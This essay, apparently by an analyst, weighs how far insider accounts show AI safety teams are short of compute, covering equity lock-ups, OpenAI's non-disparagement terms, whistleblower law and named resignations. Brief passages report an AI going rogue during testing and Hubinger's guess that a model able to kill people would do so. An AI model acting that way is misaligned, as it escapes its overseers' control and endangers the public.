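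Those who remain also have reasons to keep quiet. Many have unvested equity, meaning shares they will receive only if they stay, and its value depends on the company's success. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether stock options discourage whistleblowing at companies that had broken financial reporting rules. According to Posner (2016), companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted ordinary staff options averaging 1.37 per cent of their shares, compared with 2.44 per cent at companies where nobody did. That difference fits the idea that options discourage whistleblowing, though Sloan (2016) replied that the evidence is largely circumstantial. Companies that grant many options may differ from others in ways that also make whistleblowing rarer.

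Loyalty and the hope of influence can keep an insider in her job and quiet even when she has no money at stake. Somebody who thinks the safety team is underfunded may reasonably believe that she can do more about it from inside, and that public criticism would end her influence. If she keeps quiet for these reasons, outsiders see only that she stayed. Hirschman was wary of trading silence for influence. As City Ethics summarises his argument, an "official dissenter" who agrees to keep disputes private gives up her strongest weapon, the threat to resign and tell the public why.

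AI companies see some of what their staff write before it is published, though staff aren't necessarily writing under orders. When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he said he had shown the post to its communications staff before publishing it, and that he spoke only for himself (Carlsmith, 2025).

One clear advantage of stayers is that their knowledge is current. Green, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns*, analysed more than a million Glassdoor reviews. They found that shares in the companies whose ratings had improved most outperformed shares in those whose ratings had fallen most by 0.74 percentage points a month over the next quarter. The effect came mainly from current employees' reviews. Share prices are very different from safety budgets, but a leaver's knowledge of a budget that changes every quarter will also go out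 of date quickly. Stayers may not know what a safety team receives, though. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" even for staff.

### What staff donations show

Political donations are one of the few public signs of what current employees think, because US law requires campaigns to report donors' names and employers. In 2026, many AI company employees donated to Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported AI safety regulation. Greg Brockman was backing Leading the Future, a political network that spent $6 million against Bores. Sixteen OpenAI employees nevertheless gave Bores $86,000 directly, and 45 Anthropic employees gave him $254,000, according to Mission Local.

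Some OpenAI staff also funded Guardrails Alliance, a group set up partly to counter the network that Brockman backed. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, counted seven current employees who had given it a total of more than $215,000. Mission Local attributed $205,000 to two of them, so the other five probably gave fairly little. All seven publicly disagreed with their company's president under their own names, which is good evidence that some people who stay are discontented and willing to show it.

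Donation records are poor evidence about what the typical employee thinks. The NYU political scientist Zhao Li told Mission Local that the donors were "a subset of workers" with strong opinions, money to give and presumably secure jobs. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work in safety-related areas. Dollar totals are even less representative than donor counts. Staff at Google DeepMind gave at least $320,000, but $250,000 of it came from one engineer. The records also contain mistakes. Transformer found $17,500 in donations from someone who was listed as an OpenAI employee but had left for Anthropic in 2024.

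More importantly, the donations concern laws rather than budgets, and donation records don't show how many chips a safety team received. An employee may want regulation because she thinks her own company underfunds safety, or because she thinks it funds safety well and wants its rivals to have to do the same. The second explanation is at least as plausible at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a group on the same side as his staff.

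Some current staff are more direct. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions and push executives towards stronger safety measures. But these are elite researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, and some have favourable vesting terms. A junior member of a safety team has much less protection, so we can infer less about her opinion from her silence than we could from theirs.

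### Whether any budget would be enough

A company's defenders can argue that people who go into safety research already believe AI could be catastrophic, and would find any budget too small. This argument has some merit. Suppose a researcher would call her team's budget inadequate 90 per cent of the time when it was adequate and 98 per cent of the time when it wasn't. Her complaint would then be almost worthless as evidence, because she would make it nearly as often in either case.

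However, this objection applies to her opinion of the budget, not to her report of its size, so a reader who suspects her of this bias can discount the opinion and still use the figures. Her view of how dangerous AI is would affect a claim like "We had too little compute" but not a count like "We asked for more chips five times and got them once", although she may remember refusals better than approvals.

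A fixed disposition also can't explain why complaints change over time. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's firing and reinstatement, and they presumably feared AI just as much before. The episode may have soured their view of the company, so the timing isn't conclusive, but a real cut explains it better than permanent dissatisfaction does.

Some former safety staff also give companies credit. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that he was "overall happy" to see the update, though he criticised the company for quietly dropping a commitment to test certain modified models. His praise was for a policy rather than a budget, but a critic's objections are more informative when he doesn't condemn everything the company does.

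Managers are biased too, because an executive who needs chips for a product launch has an incentive to believe that the safety team already has enough. The safety researcher at least knows what her experiments require, and she may be the only person who can say which results the company will never get without more compute. If she names an experiment, how many chips it needed and how many she received, a specialist at another company or a university can judge whether her request was reasonable.

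It also helps to hear from someone without her stake in the answer. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chip cluster, or a researcher on a capability team that competed for the same chips, has no particular reason to think that safety work deserves more. If one of them says that the safety team's requests were refused more often than everyone else's, the claim can't be put down to safety researchers never being satisfied.

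## Non-disparagement agreements and equity as limits on what is heard

A person who leaves an AI company and says nothing about it may have no complaint, or may have signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Before May 2024, outsiders could not tell which was true of former OpenAI employees, because the company's exit agreement also forbade those who signed it from revealing that they had.

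### OpenAI's exit terms

Piper (2024) described the agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May 2024, the week Sutskever and Leike resigned. Departing employees received an agreement with a non-disparagement clause barring them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Another term barred them from acknowledging that the agreement existed. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all her vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

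The secrecy also affected current employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post published after the story broke, argues that the secrecy kept many of them from realising that OpenAI was silencing hundreds of former employees. Current employees were earning equity without knowing what they would have to promise to keep it.

Five days after Piper's first story, Vox published a second, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A letter to departing employees gave them 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When departing employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives resisted, and one wrote that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

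One departing employee refused the first agreement and took legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat, stating in new papers that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" unless he signed. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell them mainly through tender offers, which the company arranged from time to time. He would still own his shares but might be unable to sell them for years. OpenAI could carry out this threat and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

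Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but threatening to take away equity that people have already earned is not. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called it "egregious and unusual". Most departing employees who faced this threat signed the agreements.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He estimated that it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that at the time.

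### What the executives knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources said they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May Altman apologised for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

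The leaked documents make these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held staff equity. Under those documents, anyone who left and did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. OpenAI could also cut the equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and choose who could sell in a tender offer. When Vox asked how such clauses got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

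Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but he may not have read them, since chief executives sign many long legal papers. This excuse is weaker for Kwon, whose letter stated the condition in one plain sentence. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" of the practice. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, so his word alone shouldn't settle the matter. But the papers do show that OpenAI's most senior executives signed the terms, so the personnel office did not impose them on its own.

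Kwon and Altman also assured the public two months later that OpenAI was keeping its compute pledge. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back equity may well have been true, but it didn't address whether the threat of doing so had worked. That is a reason for readers to check whether the two executives' statements about compute leave out something similar.

### The release of former staff

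On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from those papers and released people from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the former employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

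The exception could matter more than its size suggests, because senior people are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause and also know the most about budgets. Outsiders still can't infer much from a former executive's silence unless they know what she signed.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release from the non-disparagement contract. Piper replied that she was confident OpenAI had widely retracted it. Both could be right, since former employees who don't want to criticise the company have little reason to announce that they are free to do so.

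The post takes its title from notices that some internet companies posted when the US government could demand customer data and forbid them to say so. Each notice stated that the company had never received such a demand, and the company could take it down if one arrived. A former employee can likewise state publicly that no agreement stops her from criticising the company. Her silence about its faults then carries much more weight. A journalist can get the same information by asking her whether she is free to criticise the company. If she will not answer, she may have signed such an agreement.

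### What is known of the other companies

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had also used non-disparagement terms. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and that it had been removing them since 1 June. Anthropic said that it had never tied the terms to vested equity, that anyone who had signed them could now say so, and that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

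McCandlish said that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic then said it was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and it released him from his agreement.

Someone who turns down severance gives up a payment she has not yet received, often a few weeks' or months' salary. OpenAI's departing employees risked losing their vested equity, which was most of what they had been paid over several years. So Anthropic's severance terms probably silenced fewer people, though outsiders don't know how many signed.

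The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, rates companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Three of the ratings are directly relevant to a complaint about resources.

| Company | Says that secrecy and non-disparagement terms cannot block safety reports | Protects responsible disclosure to the media as a last resort | Protects reports of inadequate risk management |
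|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero can mean that the institute found no information, so it does not prove that a company would punish anyone. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, and its high ratings are based largely on its answers to the institute's survey. At four of the five companies, a researcher who thinks her team is too small to manage a risk has some written basis for raising it internally. At Anthropic and Meta, nothing the institute found would protect her if she told a newspaper.

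According to Future of Life Institute (2025), Meta held a former employee to a non-disparagement agreement on the ground that she had signed it voluntarily. Former Google DeepMind employees said that the company paid leavers for up to 12 months while barring them from joining rivals, according to HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025). That arrangement does not forbid criticism, but leavers still being paid by Google have a reason to delay it, and by the time they speak, their knowledge may be a year old.

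Much less is known about xAI. It says its staff can raise concerns about "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies, but a shortage of chips would rarely count as such a threat.

### What silence is worth

Suppose ten people leave a safety team and none of them complains in public. Suppose also that half of those who leave have a grievance about resources if the company starved the team, but only 5 per cent do if it funded the team well. If everyone with a grievance speaks, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent, for a starved team and 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, for a well-funded one. Their silence is then about 600 times as likely if the team was well funded.

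If a non-disparagement clause stops four in five of the people with a grievance from speaking, each leaver from the starved team has a 10 per cent chance of speaking, and each leaver from the well-funded team has a 1 per cent chance. The probability that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, for the starved team and 0.99^10, or 90 per cent, for the well-funded team. The ratio falls to about 2.6 to 1.

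| Share of aggrieved leavers whom the clause stops | All ten silent, starved team | All ten silent, well-funded team | Silence favours the well-funded team by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 60% | about 600 to 1 |
| Half | 6% | 78% | 14 to 1 |
| Four in five | 35% | 90% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Nineteen in twenty | 78% | 98% | 1.3 to 1 |

A clause that stops only half of the people with a grievance from speaking cuts the ratio from about 600 to 14. So even an agreement that many former employees would ignore can remove most of the value of their silence as evidence.

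The same clause makes a single complaint stronger evidence that the team was starved. If all ten leavers were free to speak, exactly one complaint would be about 32 times as likely from a well-funded team as from a starved one. If a clause stops four in five of those who would complain, the chance of exactly one complaint is 39 per cent for the starved team and 9 per cent for the well-funded one, so the complaint favours the claim of starvation by about 4 to 1. A company that binds its leavers with such a clause therefore can't fairly answer a lone critic by pointing out that nobody else agrees with her.

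These figures are again based on the assumptions that leavers decide independently and that the clause deters people equally at both teams. In practice, those with the most equity had the most to lose, and they were probably the longest-serving and best-informed staff. Nobody has measured how many of OpenAI's leavers the clause stopped from speaking out. Four in five is a plausible guess, given that most people signed and the press didn't report the clause for years.

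The equity provision was four years older than the Superalignment team, so OpenAI did not write the clause to hide a shortage of compute on that team, but the clause would still have hidden one. The absence of named complaints during most of the team's ten months is therefore almost no evidence that the team had enough chips.

Leike published his posts on 17 May, six days before OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. He had resigned only that week and may not have signed anything, but he spoke out while former staff still risked penalties under the company's papers for doing so.

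### What still keeps people quiet

Kokotajlo refused the exit agreement, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him. Such agreements last after the job ends, and OpenAI's release of former employees from the non-disparagement clause did not affect them. A former researcher who is free of that clause can say that her team was "struggling for compute", because that is a criticism, but she may be disclosing confidential information if she says that it received 1.5 per cent of the company's chips in the first quarter. A complaint without numbers therefore doesn't show that the speaker has none. In an open letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained more generally that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

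OpenAI's control over share sales also remained a worry after the release. CNBC (2024) reported that a former employee wrote to the company in late May 2024 to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. He did not feel "safe from retaliation" until he had an answer. In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares while current ones could sell up to $10 million, according to Newsio (2024). Former staff also usually had to wait months longer to sell. OpenAI's documents had allowed it to buy back shares "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion". In June 2024 the company retreated from that provision and promised to treat current and former staff equally, and Fortune (2024) confirmed that it had loosened the rules in time for a large sale that December.

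Even with fair rules, a former employee who owns shares loses money if her criticism lowers their price. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, who had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he could not sell until some time after the company went public. He still said publicly that frontier developers were overvalued. His criticism was about share prices rather than safety, and one case can't show how many others kept quiet. But it does show that locked-up equity discourages criticism without preventing it.

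Ho's case also shows how small the field is. He had left to start a business that would sell training data to frontier developers, so his former employer and its rivals were his likely customers. A safety researcher who leaves one of these companies often needs a job at another, and outside researchers may need the companies for access to models. This dependence can make people hesitate to criticize the companies even when no contract restricts them.

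Fear of dismissal affects current employees. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. Some will keep quiet rather than risk their own jobs.

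### Whether the law protects a complaint about resources

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. No US law specifies how many chips an AI company must give its safety team, so a researcher who reports a shortage is usually not reporting a crime or other breach. Sayidali and colleagues make the same point about AI risks in general. Each of the following rules covers some complaints about resources, but only when they come with something else.

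According to The Information, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US investment markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements in July 2024, and OpenAI has since removed the policy. Federal rules forbid companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. A complaint that OpenAI underfunded safety work would not qualify by itself, but it could if the company had misled investors about that work, for example by overstating its spending on it. The main federal protection against retaliation for such reports covers only employees who report to the SEC, so a researcher who went only to a journalist would not have it.

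California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, protects certain employees who tell the authorities that a frontier developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel and report back every month on what they have done about a complaint. A complaint that a team has too few chips would normally not meet the first condition. The second is more likely to apply, because the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promised tests in its framework that the team could not run for lack of compute, a researcher could report a violation.

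Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes many safety researchers but probably excludes more neutral witnesses, such as the engineer who schedules jobs on the chip cluster. Illinois's SB 315 uses much the same wording about dangers and violations.

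The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. Under the accompanying code of practice, signatories should give the people responsible for those risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. An employee who reported that a signatory's safety team lacked these resources would have a good argument for protection, though breaking the code is not automatically a breach of the act. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, such as those made after the authorities have failed to act. But most of the relevant teams work in California or London, where a researcher would find it hard to rely on EU employment protections.

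The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still only a bill in the US Congress when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. It would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive that protection. A complaint about resources would qualify if the researcher could name the danger and explain how the shortage left it unaddressed, but a general complaint that safety deserved a larger share would probably not.

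In the United States, these laws mainly protect reports to officials or managers. They do little for someone who posts on social media or calls a reporter, which is how nearly all the evidence about safety resources has reached the public. A researcher who reports to officials or managers may be safer, but outsiders may never learn what she said.

### Which terms confidentiality can justify

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A departing researcher may know how an unreleased model works, where its security is weak or which methods failed, and rivals or hostile governments would want that information. A detailed record of chip use could reveal which new methods a company considers most promising. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

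Defenders of non-disparagement clauses add that a dismissed employee may not know all the facts. The company often can't correct her in public without revealing private facts about her or her colleagues, or inviting a lawsuit. It may reasonably prefer to pay for an agreement that neither side will disparage the other.

The first argument justifies a confidentiality agreement that covers technical secrets, but not a non-disparagement clause. The agreement already protects the secrets, so the clause adds only a ban on criticism, including criticism based on public facts. The second argument gives some support to a clause that a company buys with severance pay, if the employee has time to consider it and is allowed to say that she signed it. Even then, outsiders lose evidence, and their need for it may outweigh the company's interest in avoiding a public dispute.

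Neither argument supports OpenAI's other terms. Hiding the agreement protected no technical secret, and it led outsiders to think people were content when their silence had been paid for. OpenAI threatened to take people's vested equity, which they had already earned, unless they gave up their freedom to speak. A seven-day deadline made it harder for them to find a lawyer who might have pointed this out.

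A company can fairly object to publishing a log of every experiment, but it has a much weaker case for keeping a single number secret, such as the percentage of research compute that its safety team received last year. Anthropic published its own estimate of that share, 6 per cent, without revealing how any of its models works.

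## Judging one person's account

Jan Leike, David Robinson, Jacob Coxon and Devin Kim left frontier developers between 2024 and 2026 and criticised them under their own names. Only Leike said his team had lacked compute, although Robinson came close to saying safety work lacked time. Five tests help to judge how strongly one person's account supports a claim about resources.

1. Was she in a position to know? A team leader knows what her team asked for and what it got. She may not know what other teams got, or why a manager refused her.
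2. Is the claim specific enough to be wrong? "We asked for 500 chips in March and got 100" could be wrong. "Safety was not a priority" hardly could be, since a company can always care more than it does.
3. What does she gain or lose by making it? Money matters here, but so do a new job, revenge and the respect of her friends.
4. Did she say the same thing before she left? If she complained about chips in an email six months earlier, the way she left can't have caused the complaint.
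5. Does she separate what she saw from what she infers? "They refused our request" is an observation. "They refused because they don't care about safety" is an inference.

The first two tests come before motive because failing either one can end the inquiry. A person who couldn't have known the figure adds nothing, however sincere, and no record can confirm or refute a claim that is too vague. Motive is a poor place to start, though many readers start there, because nearly everyone who speaks publicly has some motive, and a person with a bad one can still report a number accurately.

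### Leike's posts of May 2024

Leike joined OpenAI in 2021 and co-led the Superalignment team, as CNN (2024) reported when he resigned. He wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting "harder and harder" to do. He would have seen his team's requests for chips and the answers, so he was in an excellent position to know this, but he was less well placed to know whether every other research team was just as short of compute.

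The claim does worse on the second test. "Sometimes" could mean one bad week in each quarter, and most researchers at a company with too few chips could say the same. Leike gave no figure, so nobody can show that he was wrong about the size of the shortage. "Harder and harder" is a little more specific because it implies a trend, and company records showing that the team's compute grew steadily that spring could contradict it.

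Soon afterwards he joined Anthropic, a rival that presents itself as more careful. That gave him a reason to make OpenAI look bad, or at least to justify his move. But a researcher who really was short of compute would also look for an employer that offered more, so the move is consistent with either a slanted account or an accurate one.

*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes a post in which Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". The post is his own later account of the dispute, so it doesn't pass the fourth test by itself, but an email from early 2024 asking for more chips would. When the team began, he was optimistic in public and called the promised fifth of OpenAI's compute a lot, so he doesn't seem to have started the job with a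 grievance.

Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week but said he trusted OpenAI to make AGI safe and beneficial, as Goldman and Kahn also reported. He and Leike could both be sincere and correct, because Sutskever was making a forecast about the company and Leike was describing his team's last few months.

Leike does well on the last test, but some of the journalists who reported his posts do worse. His sentence about compute describes what his team experienced, and his line about "shiny products" is an interpretation of the company's priorities. The Decoder added, about OpenAI's compute pledge, that "apparently, that promise was not kept", but Leike did not write that. It also reported that he wanted more "computing bandwidth" for safety, although he had written only "bandwidth", which in an office usually means time and attention. CNN paraphrased him as saying that the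 team was "under-resourced", a word that also covers staff and money. The Decoder's inference about the pledge may well be right, but treating it as Leike's testimony credits him with a much stronger claim than he made.

Leike's posts are good evidence that the team was sometimes short of compute, but they give almost no indication of how short. The percentages come from anonymous sources.

### Robinson on care and speed

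David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced that he had quit in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He also wrote that it "sprints from one launch to the next" and is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, 2026).

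Time is a safety resource, so this would be a resource claim if it included an amount, for example that testers had six days with a new model when their plan called for fifteen. Few people were better placed to give such a figure than the man who wrote the reports, though his confidentiality agreement may have stopped him. Without one, he is comparing OpenAI with his own standard of care, so no launch schedule could prove him wrong.

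Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Adding those backups would take a lot of staff and time, but it doesn't follow that he accused OpenAI of refusing a request for either.

He is careful about what he claims to know. He presents his main judgement as a belief and describes his former colleagues as smart people who "work hard, and try to make good choices". His main example, OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, doesn't depend on his word.

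OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the week of Robinson's essay because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin. If that's right, OpenAI doesn't always rush to launch. But one shelved launch doesn't show that testers had enough time before the 12 earlier ones. Robinson could have settled that question by saying how long they had.

### Coxon, and Hubinger's agreement

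Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote in a post that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Newton (2026) quotes the post in *The AI safety vibe shift*.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Coxon's complaint is about the race between companies rather than underfunding. A company could double its safety staff and still fall short in his sense, if competition made it build stronger models faster than anyone could make them safe.

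He would also have been a poor source on a safety team's budget. A pretraining researcher sees how fast capability work moves and how many chips it uses, but usually learns a safety team's share from a colleague or an internal presentation. Still, if he had said that safety teams got too few chips, nobody could have accused him of arguing for his own budget.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

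Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, but "trying its best" is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that Anthropic isn't acting responsibly, so he doesn't count as a second witness to that charge. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also replied publicly, and Fortune (2026) wrote that he and Hubinger had confirmed "some of Coxon's assertions". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo (2026) concluded from this in *I Agree With Jacob* that the disagreement "was never about the facts". That goes too far, because people who agree that AI could kill everyone can still disagree about whether Anthropic gives its safety teams enough staff and compute.

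Hubinger does well on most of the tests. He leads the work he was describing, and Anthropic could prove him wrong by producing a plan. He gave similar warnings long before Coxon resigned. In a 2022 talk that Newton quotes, he guessed that a model which thought it could kill us would do so. But having no plan is different from having no resources. Perhaps nobody knows how to align superintelligence, in which case more chips might not help. Hubinger would have been making a claim about resources if he had said his team had a promising experiment but could not get the compute to run it.

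### Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first hires that year and became a senior leader within months, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court. He alleges that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, defied his instructions and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim wanted. Kim also says that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

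Kim's account is the most specific of those from the four people who left. He names a person, a month and an event, and a court could check each against calendars, emails and testimony from Ba, who has since left xAI. Kim's slides could be especially useful because he would have prepared them before he had a claim for damages. They could also show whether he was asking for more testers or compute. The allegations in the Claims Journal article concern mechanisms and priorities, so they don't amount to a claim that his team lacked staff or compute.

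A complaint sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove. His lawyers choose what goes into it, and in California he usually doesn't have to swear that it is true. Kim observed that Ba fired him, but he is inferring that Ba did so because of the safety warnings, and xAI may offer another reason.

Kim also had more to gain than the others. He is seeking damages, and he filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut, when bad publicity could do the most harm. A week earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had named him its president. Even his praise for Musk's intentions may help him in court, because he can argue that he was carrying out Musk's wishes when Ba fired him.

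| Speaker and position | Specific claim | Resource claim? | Interest | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team | The team was sometimes short of compute | Yes, without an amount | Soon joined a rival; spoke while critics still risked their equity | The team's requests and allocations, month by month |
| Robinson, author of OpenAI's safety reports | The pace of launches leaves too little care | Nearly: time, without an amount | Attention; gave up his job | Days allowed for testing before each launch |
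| Coxon, pretraining researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Both companies are racing and acting irresponsibly | No | Enormous attention; gave up unvested equity | Little, beyond the companies' record on releases |
| Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | No | Still depends on the company he was criticising | A written plan that outside experts could assess |
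| Kim, former leader at xAI | Ba rejected safety mechanisms and fired him | No | Damages; presidency of a safety nonprofit | Emails, slides and sworn testimony |

### Statements against interest

People seldom tell lies that cost them money or embarrass them, so a statement that harms the speaker deserves more weight. US federal courts use the same reasoning to admit some second-hand statements they would otherwise exclude. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

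How strongly a claim of a compute shortage counts as evidence depends heavily on who makes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serving head of safety would publicly admit a shortage 5 per cent of the time if there was one and 0.1 per cent of the time if there wasn't. Her admission would favour a real shortage by 50 to 1. Suppose also that a former employee who now works for a rival would complain 40 per cent of the time if there was a shortage and 20 per cent of the time if there wasn't. His complaint would favour a real shortage by only 2 to 1, even if he used the same words.

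Hubinger comes closest to the first case. He runs the research he described as not clearly on track, and his employer was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing in history. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, grants that critics can reasonably call it marketing when AI companies warn about their own products. A company that says its technology could kill everyone is also saying that the technology is extremely powerful. The admission that Anthropic has no plan is harder to explain as marketing, so it deserves more weight than the 10 per cent figure.

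Coxon answered the same suspicion by pointing out that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He resigned two months before the vesting date, which is strong evidence that he sincerely wanted to go. But after resigning he had no Anthropic shares, so he had less to lose by criticising the company than someone with vested equity would have had. The rule about interest applies to what a person loses by making the statement, and most of Coxon's loss came from resigning.

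Leaving can also bring an insider attention. Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, which paddo put at 28 times the figure for Leike's. That implies about 6 million views for Leike, whose posts did contain a resource claim. Someone who wants an audience therefore has much more reason to talk about extinction than about chip allocations. A person trying to get as much attention as possible would not have qualified the claim with "sometimes", as Leike did.

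Other people who leave get a job or funding. Leike found work at a rival, and Kim now leads an organisation that works to reduce the danger he says xAI ignored. A former researcher who founds a safety nonprofit has to raise money, often from donors who already think AI companies are careless. An honest critic would get the same offers, so these rewards don't show that anyone lied. But readers should ask what a person got in return before giving extra weight to an account because the person made a sacrifice.

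The order of events can help a reader judge an account. Kim already had his new job when he filed the lawsuit, so the job may have influenced how he told his story. It is much less likely to have influenced any warning he gave his managers in the summer of 2025. A written warning from that summer would be better evidence than anything he has said since.

### Details that nobody can check

Specific details make an insider's account sound much more like a real memory, but each one could be wrong. Suppose that instead of saying "they refused us chips", a former researcher says that on a Tuesday in March a vice president read her request for 400 chips, laughed, and told her to try again next year. If there are five details and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent.

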